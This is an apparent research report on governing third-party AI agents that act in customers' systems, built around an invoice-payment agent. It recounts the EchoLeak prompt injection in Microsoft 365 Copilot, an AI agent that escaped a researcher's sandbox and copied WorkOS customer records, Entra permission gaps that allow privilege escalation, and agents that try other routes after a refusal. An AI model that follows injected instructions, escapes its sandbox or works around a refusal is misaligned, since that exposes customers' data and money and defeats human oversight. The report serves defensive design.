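In early May 2025, Asana, which sells project management software, launched an optional MCP server that let customers connect AI tools to the information they kept in Asana. On 4 June, Asana found a bug in the server that could show one customer's data to another customer's users. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack caused the bug, and quotes Asana's notice to customers, which said the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server.

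The problem may have affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files, but only those that the person using the AI tool had permission to see. A customer that had connected the server through an account with narrow access therefore had less data at risk.

Asana found the bug itself and kept the server off from 5 to 17 June, SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reported. It also reset every connection, so customers didn't need to revoke anything but had to set their connections up again. They couldn't control the part that failed, because Asana's software handled the separation of one customer's data from another's.

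Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. An organisation that turns Copilot on lets it read whatever the employee asking can read. The researchers found that an outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering an employee, it could follow the instructions and pass internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers got past the filters Microsoft already had against this kind of prompt injection.

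Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical. For about four months, customers were using an assistant with a serious flaw that they didn't know about and couldn't have fixed.

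Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a product that businesses were using, but the only known attack was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

### Breaches from July to November 2026

Several more vendors disclosed breaches in the second half of 2026. Three of the breaches involved credentials that customers had stored with a vendor.

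Northflank hosts applications and databases. On 30 October it told customers to assume that an attacker had decrypted all their environment variables, and some customers reported that strangers were using their AI service keys. According to the company's timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), an alert from the security company Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC, and Northflank's engineers applied a first fix to the network at 12:02. The response was quick, but the fix couldn't cancel any stolen keys. Each customer had to do that with the companies that had issued them.

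Two days later, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and AI agents for software developers, announced a similar theft. Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, says an attacker accessed some customers' environment variables. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been collecting stolen AI keys for "LLM-jacking", which means running AI models at someone else's expense.

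Airbyte moves data between its customers' systems, so it has to store the credentials for those systems. On 16 November, an attacker exploited weaknesses in internet-facing parts of its service and reached some of those credentials. Airbyte's chief executive, Tricot (2026), reports in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that about 20% of cloud customers were involved. Airbyte took its cloud service offline and restored most of it on 19 and 20 November. It also replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions.

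Tricot believes the attack was part of a wave of attacks that autonomous AI agents had made possible. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack on his company, because the attackers moved so fast and understood Vercel so well. Both may be right, but speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too.

A vendor breach can also begin with a flaw in the vendor's service rather than with stored credentials. Cypress (2026) used the cloud version of Metabase, a tool for analysing data. On 31 July, an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in that service to query some of Cypress's data. Metabase told Cypress six days later.

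In November, a break-in at Fireworks AI, a supplier to the document software company Notion, exposed the text of AI chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the chats couldn't be linked to anyone, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). The attackers didn't need access to Notion's or its customers' systems, because the chats were already at Fireworks AI. The invoice agent carries the same risk each time its publisher sends an invoice to an outside model provider.

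A breach at WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, differs from the other cases because neither WorkOS nor its customers had ever given access to the AI agent involved. A security researcher's agent escaped its testing environment and copied customer records from an internal sales tool, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The agent's first known access was on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries five days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026).

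Also in October, AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents could have exploited a flaw in the software or used a credential stolen from its vendor, so the report adds little about vendor access.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Main cause | Who raised the alarm | Time until the access or flaw ended | Part played by an AI model |
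| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift | Theft of tokens that the publisher stored | Salesloft issued the first alert | 12 days for Salesforce data, longer for email | None; the attacker used the tokens directly |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Theft of a token from one employee's broad grant | Context.ai for its own break-in; Vercel's information revealed the token theft | Weeks, from March into April | None known; the employee granted access so that agents could act |
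| Klue | A forgotten credential, then theft of tokens | Probably Salesforce or ReliaQuest | About a day for Salesforce data | None reported |
| Asana | A defect in keeping customers apart | Asana | At most about a month | None; AI tools used the faulty connection |
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection | Outside researchers | About four months from report to fix | Copilot could follow an outsider's instructions |

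EchoLeak is the only one of the five cases in which a model's behaviour was the problem, and it has no known victims. The thefts at Drift, Context.ai and Klue would have worked just as well if those companies had not used AI. For a customer considering the invoice agent, how the publisher handles its credentials is therefore at least as urgent a question as what the model might do.

AI was still part of the reason Drift and Context.ai held the access they did. An agent that acts in other applications has to connect to them, so its publisher accumulates access tokens, and users may grant it more access than it needs. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel came about this way. Agents probably make an old weakness more common, although none of these reports measures by how much.

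The customer counts are hard to compare. Asana counted about 1,000 customers whose data might have been visible to another customer, with no attacker looking for it. In the Drift incident, for which Google gave a figure of 700, an attacker exported records and searched them for passwords. Vercel and Northflank gave no totals.

Public cases are also a biased sample. A theft that affects dozens of companies is hard to keep quiet because the vendor has to warn its customers, some of them publish their own accounts, and the attackers may advertise what they took. Security companies then write about it, partly because they sell protection against such attacks. If the invoice agent misread an email and overpaid a furniture supplier by £200, the customer might never notice, or the publisher might refund the money without anyone else hearing of it. A successful prompt injection can also go unnoticed,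 because the agent uses access it already has and its reply may look normal.

The shortage of public cases of a publisher's agent misbehaving inside a customer's tenant is therefore only weak evidence that such failures are rare. The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate of credential theft, because they don't count the vendor connections that ran without trouble.

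## How can the same safety rules hold on both sides?

The attacker in the Drift theft bypassed Drift's own software and any rules in it. A rule works only at an enforcement point, a place where software can check an action and block it before it happens. The invoice agent's path has six enforcement points, split among the publisher, the model provider, the customer and the platform operator.

### The enforcement points

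AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that safety checks belong between the agent and its tools, because prompt injection or a mistake can lead the model to break a limit that exists only in its instructions. Amazon sells a product that works this way, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

| Enforcement point | Who controls it | What it can block | What it can't check |
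| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model provider; the publisher writes the instructions | Some harmful requests, unreliably | Whether the customer's rules permit the action |
| Control software | The publisher | Any step before the tool call goes out, and runs that go on too long | Customer rules that nobody has entered into it; use of a stolen token |
| Tool connector | The publisher, or the customer if it runs in the customer's tenant | Unlisted tools, the wrong tenant, amounts over a limit | Whether the email behind the request was genuine |
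| Network gateway (a checkpoint for traffic between systems) | Whichever company runs it | Connections to unapproved destinations, and sometimes particular tool calls | Traffic that takes another route |
| Identity service | The platform operator runs it; the customer decides the grants | New tokens for an agent that the customer has disabled or never approved | What the agent does with a token it already has |
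| System holding the data | The platform operator or another software company runs it; the customer sets access | Reads and writes beyond the account's rights, or against the system's own rules | The instructions and emails that led to the request |

The publisher controls the checks nearest the model, where the software has the invoice, the purchase order and the email about the price rise. The customer and the platform operator control the checks nearest the data. Those checks have less context, but they still apply to an attacker using a stolen token.

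### What the publisher can stop

Colon (2026) points out in *Designing AI guardrails for apps and agents in Marketplace* that a publisher's controls can't stop what happens inside another company's systems. The publisher's last chance to stop an action is at its own outbound boundary, meaning the control software, connector or gateway that sends the request. Once the accounting system has accepted a payment draft, the publisher can only request that the customer's system delete it.

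Colon lists controls for that boundary. In the invoice agent they would work like this:

- **Listed tools only.** The connector accepts calls to search the mailbox, read a purchase order and write a payment draft. It rejects every other call, including one to a tool that the model has invented.
- **Expected tenant only.** If the agent is working for customer A and a tool call contains customer B's tenant identifier, the connector rejects the call. This guards against the confused deputy problem.
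- **Limits on steps and time.** The furniture invoice took three replies from the model. A cap of 15 replies and five minutes would leave room for harder invoices and still stop an agent that keeps searching for a purchase order that doesn't exist. Colon gives no numbers, so each publisher has to find its own.
- **No check, no action.** If the service that evaluates the rules is down, the connector refuses to act. Engineers call this failing closed.

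Failing closed means that a short outage in the rule service holds up every customer's invoices. It is probably still the better choice for payments, because a late payment is easier to put right than a fraudulent one.

Colon also recommends an idempotency key, a unique label on each write. Suppose the accounting system saves the £3,600 draft but its confirmation gets lost, so the publisher's software tries again. The label lets the accounting system recognise the second request as a repeat instead of saving another draft for the same chairs.

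The publisher's software can enforce a customer's rule only if it receives that rule. A publisher can block payments above £10,000 for every customer, but it won't know that one customer's limit is £5,000 unless that customer tells it.

### Which actions actually go through

When a signed-in user asks the agent to do something, four parties have a say. The effective permission is the set of actions that all four permit:

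effective permission = publisher allows ∩ customer allows ∩ user holds ∩ resource accepts

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, meaning the actions that appear in every set. The resource is the system that holds the data, such as the mail service or the accounting system.

Say a clerk asks the agent to deal with the furniture invoice and tidy up the related records. The model proposes five actions, and the four parties disagree about them.

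| Proposed action | Publisher | Customer | Clerk | Resource | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft the £3,600 payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes ahead |
| Release the payment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Search the payroll folder for the supplier's name | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Date the draft in a month the accountants have closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

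An administrator who checked only the customer's settings would expect four of these actions to work, but only one does. When there are several limits on an amount, the lowest applies. If the publisher's limit is £10,000, the customer's £5,000, the clerk's £4,000 and the accounting system's £50,000, the agent can draft payments of up to £4,000 for this clerk.

Under the formula, removing one check can widen the agent's access. At two in the morning no user is signed in, so the agent runs on an application permission and the clerk's limits no longer apply. The search of the payroll folder now succeeds, because only the clerk's lack of access was blocking it.

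A thief who steals the agent's token bypasses a different check, the publisher's ban on releasing payments, because the thief doesn't use the publisher's software. Everyone else in the table allows the release. The customer could have prevented this by never granting the agent permission to release payments. Any action the agent should never take needs a block on the customer's side too, even if the publisher promises that its software won't attempt it.

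### When the two sides mean different things

The intersection makes sense only if everyone describes actions and data in the same way. Take the customer's rule that any payment above £5,000 needs a second approver. The finance team means the total including value added tax, but the publisher's connector sends the amount before tax:

£4,800 + 20% tax = £5,760

The rule compares £4,800 with £5,000 and lets the payment through without a second approver. The software works as its makers intended, but the customer doesn't get the protection it thought it had.

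The two companies may also describe the same action in different ways. For example, the customer might forbid changes to bank details, while the publisher has a tool called `update_supplier` that can change a supplier's bank account. The publisher classes this tool as routine because people mostly use it to correct phone numbers. A rule that blocks only tools with "bank" in their names will not block it. Similar problems arise when the two companies use different labels for confidential data.

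Even a short rule can change meaning when it is written as code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That error is harmless, but the same error in a prohibition would allow an action the rule was meant to block.

Amazon's AWS Greenlight, which was in preview in December 2026, turns a company's written policies into formal rules and looks for gaps and conflicts in them, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). Before the rules take effect, it works through the possible orders of tool calls and can find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent might have permission both to edit a supplier's bank account and to draft that supplier's payment.

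*AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report from CBINEWS, describes the limits of the analysis. A rule for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and the analysis assumes that tools report their actions truthfully. Frank Dickson, an analyst whom CBINEWS interviewed, said mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent but can't show that they are the right rules. The tax mistake above would pass a consistency check because the rule creates no contradiction.

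Before the agent goes live, the publisher and the customer need to agree whether amounts include tax, which currency a limit uses and which tools can alter a bank account. They should then send a few forbidden requests through the real connection to see whether anything blocks them.

### Design one: the publisher sets the rules and the customer adjusts them

Many publishers would put all the settings in their own product. Frontegg's *Delegated AI Governance* documents one version, which the company sells to software companies. The publisher sets outer limits, and each customer can tighten them but not loosen them. If the publisher allows transactions up to $100,000, a customer can lower its own limit to $50,000 but can't raise it to $150,000. An explicit ban at either level overrides any permission, and a customer that sets nothing gets the publisher's defaults.

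The publisher knows what its tools do, so it can offer settings in business terms, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved suppliers. A small customer with no security staff gets sensible limits from the first day. A company with 30 employees may not be able to run any other design properly.

The weakness is that the customer depends on the publisher to apply the rules. In Frontegg's scheme, the customer's administrators can't view the publisher's outer limits. Frontegg's documentation also contradicts itself on whether the publisher can edit a customer's rules. One passage describes view-only access, but a table lists the right to edit. A customer should find out which is correct before relying on its own settings.

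Frontegg also lets customers create rules by chatting with an AI assistant, which means the assistant can change the limits on agents. If it also reads email from outsiders, a successful prompt injection could loosen the customer's own rules, though not the publisher's outer limits.

### Design two: the customer sets the rules at a gateway

A customer can instead send agents' requests through a gateway that it controls and write the rules there. Google's version works with a registry, a directory of the agents, tools and other destinations that an organisation has approved. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, an outgoing request goes through these checks:

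1. The gateway intercepts the request and identifies the agent that sent it.
2. It looks for an access policy that lets this agent reach this destination. An administrator can also set an outer boundary that the agent's other permissions can't exceed.
3. It looks up the destination in the registry. An unregistered destination needs an explicit policy for its address, and without one the gateway denies the request.
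4. It runs any content checks that the administrator has added. These can scan for prompt injection and sensitive data, or apply rules in plain language about how agents may use tools.
5. It forwards the request if everything has passed.

Amazon's counterpart became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once administrators attach a set of rules to the gateway, it blocks every tool call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. The rules are written in Cedar, a language Amazon designed for access decisions. Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary English, but the service translates it into Cedar before enforcing it because AWS considers natural language too ambiguous for the check itself. Google allows plain-language rules in the check, in addition to its stricter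 access policies.

Amazon's gateway can take the user's identity from a signed token instead of from the model's text. A manipulated model might still request the wrong amount, but it can't pass off a clerk as a finance director. The gateway also leaves out of the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny.

With a gateway, the customer's own staff can write one set of rules for agents from many publishers, and no publisher can switch those rules off. But getting the agents' traffic to pass through the gateway is difficult. Google's outgoing checks cover agents that run on two of its own services, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. The invoice agent runs in the publisher's environment, so a gateway like this in the customer's environment wouldn't handle its outgoing requests. Google can inspect the content of incoming requests, but it can't apply its registry and access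 policies to them.

Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes an extension to computers outside Google's cloud, but the extension is in limited preview. The publisher could run a gateway itself, which would put the rules back under its control.

A customer can get around this by making its accounting tools reachable only through a gateway that it runs. This takes some engineering, and the customer has to find and close every older route. If the publisher's agent has a token that also works directly with the accounting system, it can bypass the gateway. Greenlight has the same limit. CBINEWS notes that Greenlight's permission analysis covers the gateway an administrator names but doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another.

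Google's gateway can identify a particular tool only when the agent uses MCP. For other web traffic, it can allow or deny the destination, but its access rules can't distinguish a request to read an invoice from a request to pay one.

### Design three: the platform operator enforces the rules

The platform operator already runs the identity service and often the mailbox, so it can build the checks into those services. Microsoft Agent 365 is the broadest example. The customer chooses the settings, and Microsoft's systems apply them.

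According to Microsoft, an administrator can block an agent across the organisation or block a tool server for every agent. Microsoft first offered the tool-server block to customers in its early-access programme. Microsoft (2025) also describes blocking a single capability, such as sending email. On the developer's side, Microsoft's *Add and manage tools* requires developers to list each tool server their agent uses and the permission it needs. The names and permissions come from Microsoft's catalogue, so the publisher and the customer's administrator see the same list, which removes some of the confusion over categories.

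These controls act on whole agents, tool servers or capabilities, so a £5,000 payment limit would have to go in the accounting system or the publisher's software. Microsoft's *Activate Approved MCP Servers and Manage Tool Access* rates setting up the controls as medium effort, since the customer has to review the catalogue, activate what it approves and set permissions for each agent.

Coverage beyond Microsoft's own products is growing but uneven. In November, Microsoft announced that agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, OpenAI and others would automatically get identities in Entra, with the rollout due to finish in December. The feature is in preview, and what administrators can do with those agents varies by platform. According to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, the network controls that came with Agent 365's general release cover agents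 built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and agents on employees' devices. So they would not cover an invoice agent running on a publisher's servers.

Microsoft is also previewing a way to manage agents in many tenants from one place. A publisher could use it to keep all 40 customers on the same settings, but would need administrative rights in each customer's tenant because the feature relies on delegated administration. That is a lot of access to give a publisher for consistent settings, especially after the thefts at Drift and Klue. The feature makes more sense for a company with several tenants of its own, or for an IT firm that already runs its clients' systems.

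For the invoice agent, a mixture is probably best. The customer should put its absolute bans, such as those on releasing payments or reading payroll, in the identity service and the accounting system, where they still apply after a theft. The publisher can handle limits that depend on the contents of an invoice. A gateway is worth adding if the customer can force the traffic through it. This judgement is based on how the systems work, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Frontegg don't report whether customers that use these products have fewer incidents.

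### How the rules drift apart

A publisher and a customer can agree on every rule and later disagree, even if nobody changes a rule. Suppose the publisher replaces a tool called `change_bank_details` with the broader `update_supplier`. All 40 customers get the new tool on the same day, but their settings differ.

A list of permitted tools works much better than a list of forbidden ones when a publisher changes its tools. Customer A permits only the tools on its list, so its gateway blocks the call to the new tool and the agent stops correcting supplier records. Someone complains, and an administrator fixes the problem. Customer B allows everything except `change_bank_details`, so the new tool gets through and the ban no longer has any effect. Nobody complains, because the agent still works.

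A new model or a rewritten prompt can have a similar effect even if the tools don't change. If the old model always submitted one payment per invoice and the new one sometimes splits a £6,000 invoice into two £3,000 payments, a £5,000 limit on each payment stops working.

Microsoft's *ai apps & agents technical series* advises publishers to treat the model version, prompts, tool definitions and limits as parts of a release, just like program code. The publisher gives the bundle a version number, tests it and keeps the previous version ready. This is called version pinning, and it means that no pinned part changes until the publisher decides to change it. If something goes wrong, the publisher sends traffic back to the previous version. That restores the old behaviour, but any payments the agent drafted in the meantime remain in the customers' accounts.

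Staged release limits how many customers a fault reaches. The publisher might start with its own test tenant, then go to two customers, then ten more, then the remaining 28. Microsoft suggests limiting a new model at first to a small share of requests, or to certain customers or types of request. The publisher would do better to pick early customers whose settings differ, because even five on-off settings allow 32 combinations, and the first two customers can cover at most two of them. If it always starts with its friendliest customers, it may not find customer B's problem until the last stage.

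Customers who install the agent themselves can test a release before using it on live records. Customers of a hosted agent can do this only if the publisher provides a test version with their settings.

One successful test proves little, because an agent can handle the same invoice differently on different runs. Suppose a new version breaks a rule in 2% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that 20 of them show no violation at all is:

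0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The publisher would conclude that the new version was fine two times out of three. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 runs. The publisher also has to repeat the tests after each change to the model, prompt or tools, and on a regular schedule because the model provider may alter supporting systems that the publisher can't pin.

Customers also edit their rules, and an edit that looks stricter can allow more. AWS gives the example of a shop whose agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exception covers only limited-edition orders above 200 items. Under the longer rule, an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that it wouldn't have got before. Amazon's analysis tool compares the two versions and marks the new one as more permissive. Because it compares only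 the rules, it can't detect when a new model behaves differently under unchanged rules.

A customer can test a new rule before enforcing it. AWS calls this log-only mode, and Google has an audit mode that reports what the rules "would have blocked". Either would show customer A that the publisher's new tool was about to stop working. A gateway in this mode doesn't block anything, so if a customer forgets to switch it to enforcement, it will record violations without preventing them.

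## How should limits tighten when an agent has elevated permissions?

So far a clerk has released every payment the invoice agent drafted. Suppose the customer now gives the agent the elevated permission to release money as well, so that nobody has to handle small bills by hand. Someone can fix a draft to the wrong bank account in a few minutes, but the bank may not be able to recover a transfer.

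Colon names four operations that should wait for a person by default (delete, approve, transfer and send) but gives no method for sorting the rest into actions that may proceed, need approval or must never happen.

### Sorting actions by risk

Five facts help to classify an action: which permission it uses, whether anyone can undo it, how much money it moves, whose tenant it touches and who started the task.

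The level of permission an action requires doesn't always match how hard the action is to undo. An agent needs permission to edit records to correct a supplier's phone number, but a clerk can change the number back. Sending an email takes a fairly ordinary permission, even though the email can't be unsent.

Nearly everything the invoice agent does crosses from the publisher's environment into the customer's, so a rule that tightened limits at every crossing would treat nearly all its actions as equally risky. The software should instead check whether an action involves a third tenant, such as another customer's.

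Outsiders start most of this agent's tasks by sending invoices. An invoice that matches a purchase order is probably for something the customer wanted, because someone on the customer's staff wrote the order before the invoice arrived.

A publisher could combine the five facts into one score, but then a small amount might cancel out a suspicious bank account. Letting the strictest rule win avoids that. A rule table for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented thresholds:

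| Action | Proceed | Ask a person | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a payment | The invoice has a purchase order | The invoice has no purchase order | The order belongs to another customer |
| Release a payment | Up to £500 including tax, the invoice matches the order, and the bank account is on file | Any other payment to an account on file | The account isn't on file |
| Change bank details or delete a record | | | Always |

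Three payments show how it works:

1. A stationer bills £180 for printer paper. The invoice matches the order and the account is on file, so the agent pays it.
2. The furniture supplier bills £3,600 for the chairs. The account is on file, but the amount is over £500 and the total differs from the order by £200. Either reason is enough to make the agent ask.
3. A cleaning firm bills £240, which matches its order. The PDF adds that the firm has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent may not pay that account or add it to the records, so it leaves the invoice for a clerk, who phones the firm on the number already on file.

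A limit based only on the amount would have allowed payment of the third invoice and blocked the second, although the third looks much more like fraud.

The limits in the table would still let a faulty agent pay one £490 order 20 times, sending out £9,800 without asking anyone. A daily cap of £2,000 on the total the agent releases by itself would stop it after four payments.

The software that applies the table should take the amount and account number from the payment draft rather than from the model's description of it, because prompt injection can alter that description.

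### Narrowing the permission itself

A thief with a stolen token can skip a rule table in the publisher's software, so the permissions need to be narrow as well.

The customer can give the agent two identities. One reads the mailbox and the purchase orders but can't write anything. The other writes drafts and releases payments but can't open the mailbox, so planted text doesn't reach it directly. The first should pass the second only a few fixed fields, such as the order number and the amount, because free text written by the model could carry a planted instruction. In Entra, inherited permissions can undo the split without anyone noticing, and the split doesn't protect against someone who steals the blueprint's credential.

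The customer can also limit which resources the agent may change. Colon suggests, for example, restricting writes to one site in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The invoice agent could have write access to the British payments ledger but not the German one.

Access can be temporary too. If the customer pays its suppliers on Thursday afternoons, the agent needs permission for perhaps two hours a week to release payments. In Microsoft Entra, requests for extra access can go through an access package, which can include group memberships, permissions and administrative roles. An agent can request a package for itself, so the customer should make sure that a person decides whether to approve it.

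Companies have long used temporary access to restrict vendors' human administrators, partly because vendors get such broad access by default. *Azure Just-in-Time feature*, a customer guide from the storage company Everpure, explains how this works for managed applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The publisher automatically becomes a Contributor or Owner of everything in the application's part of the customer's environment unless the customer turns on just-in-time access.

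With just-in-time access, the publisher can always view the customer's environment but must ask before changing anything. Microsoft's *Enable and request just-in-time access for Azure Managed Applications* describes how the publisher requests greater access for a set period. The customer approves the start time and duration, and the access then expires, according to Microsoft's *Configure and approve just-in-time access for Azure Managed Applications*. Mendix, which sells tools for building software, uses this for scheduled upgrades. It emails the customer the date, the time and a list of affected environments, and asks the customer to approve access for each one.

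Azure Lighthouse, a service for IT firms that manage other companies' systems, can similarly limit how long elevated access lasts. In Microsoft's example, a firm's staff can take on a privileged role for up to eight hours before they return to read-only access. The customer can also require multifactor sign-in, which needs a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

Temporary access and multifactor sign-in suit people better than software. Eight hours of elevated access is reasonable for someone repairing a server, but an agent that released one payment a minute could release 480 in that time. An agent's temporary access therefore needs a cap on the number or value of its actions as well as an end time. Multifactor sign-in has no direct equivalent for software that runs unattended.

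### What Entra refuses to grant

In Entra, Microsoft bars agents from the Global Administrator role, which controls nearly everything in a tenant, and from the roles that manage users and assign privileged roles. Microsoft says agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role".

Microsoft's own list doesn't fit that description. In June 2026 it had more than 80 roles that an agent could hold. Datadog Security Labs pointed out that they included Exchange Administrator, which runs an organisation's email system. The list also included SharePoint Administrator, Billing Administrator and an administrator role for Business Central, the accounting software. Another role on the list approves requests through Customer Lockbox, so a customer could let an agent decide whether Microsoft's support engineers may open the customer's data.

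Microsoft has since loosened one restriction. In June, customers couldn't give an agent a custom role, a set of permissions that the customer chooses. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, they could by November, though Microsoft still restricted the privileged administrator roles. Custom roles could make agents safer because a customer can build one narrower than any standard role, but a careless administrator can also build a broad one.

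Entra's limits on agent permissions also have gaps. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, Entra refused 97 and accepted 944. Most of those accepted are presumably harmless, but Compass considers six of them dangerous. For example, Entra refused the permission to manage all applications but accepted one to update them, which is enough to add a credential to an application and then sign in as it. Another of the six lets an agent assign roles. Compass used it to make an account it controlled a Global Administrator, a role the agent itself can't hold.

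The AI Administrator role, also on the list, raises a similar problem because an agent with that role might be able to take over other agents. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* announced that people with the role would get more power over agents and their credentials, and Compass Security found that they could add credentials to an organisation's blueprints.

Datadog Security Labs advises against giving agents high-risk privileges. The invoice agent doesn't need any of these roles, and a publisher that asks for one should have to explain why.

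### Placing the approval gate

Colon recommends a pause for approval whenever an agent's plan shifts from reading to writing. An agent that mostly answers questions would rarely pause. But the invoice agent writes a draft for every invoice, so a customer with 200 invoices a day would get 200 approval requests just to create drafts that a clerk still has to check. Because drafts are easy to delete, this agent should instead pause for approval before it releases money.

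The gate also has to handle an agent that tries a different approach after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. If a clerk refuses the £3,600 payment, the model might next propose two payments of £1,800. The software should record the refusal against the invoice, so that the refusal applies to every later attempt to pay it.

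The customer's staff should approve payments, preferably someone authorized to make the payment themselves. The publisher's engineers don't know whether the customer agreed to, say, more expensive chairs. Neither does the customer's IT administrator, who should approve new permissions but not bills. The person who requests a payment should not also approve it. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes this separation for an agent that repairs cloud systems. An engineer requests a fix and the agent drafts a plan, but only an administrator can approve it.

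Updates to an agent may also need approval. Microsoft's *Configure Agent Publishing and Deployment Controls* recommends that customers approve new versions, because an update could otherwise give a previously reviewed agent data sources or permissions that nobody had checked.

Approvers need more than a description of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may be somewhere else entirely. "Release £3,600 to the furniture supplier?" is accurate, but it leaves out everything that makes the payment questionable. A useful request would show:

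- the order for £3,400 beside the invoice for £3,600
- the original email in which the buyer accepted the new price, rather than the model's summary of it
- the bank account, and the date when anyone last changed it
- a warning that the bank may not be able to reverse the payment

When a clerk approves an invoice payment, the approval should apply only to that invoice, amount and account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work by Wang on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. If the invoice, amount or account changes after the clerk approves the payment, the software should require a new approval.

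Another design keeps the elevated permission away from the agent. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes an agent that can only propose an email. Once an employee approves it, the backend (the server software behind the agent) gets a token based on that employee's sign-in and sends the email. The agent never holds a token for sending mail, and the mail server can identify the employee who approved the email.

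Stevens warns that whoever controls the backend can act as recently active employees. With a hosted agent, the publisher would have that control, so the customer would do better to have its own accounting system release the money under the clerk's account.

### Do people check what they approve?

The best evidence comes from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users can have it ask for permission before it runs a command or let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

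The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between a user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people who check less beforehand may also have more to interrupt. Watching is a poor substitute for approval when the agent releases money, because the payment may have gone through by the time anyone steps in.

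The same researchers examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified each call individually, without access to the rest of that company's system.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users were approving 97% of individual requests by August. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had cited an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so neither figure proves that users were careless.

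To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. A separate classifier that judges each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

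The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053:

937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%

On these figures, a human reviewer added about half a percentage point to the automated check, and 110 dangerous commands got past both.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and its testers worked in a test environment with no personal stake in the outcome. A finance clerk accountable for a payment may well check more carefully. Anthropic didn't test that, so the 13.6% is a warning for the invoice agent's customer but not an estimate of how its clerks would perform.

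Reports of real damage suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

### When there are too many requests

These results support a common objection to approval gates: people who get too many requests stop reading them, so the company has a record of approval but no real review.

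Asking for approval less often can only be part of the answer. If the rule table sends 20 of the day's 200 invoices to a clerk, the clerk sees fewer than 50 requests, the point after which Anthropic's testers did worst. But those testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

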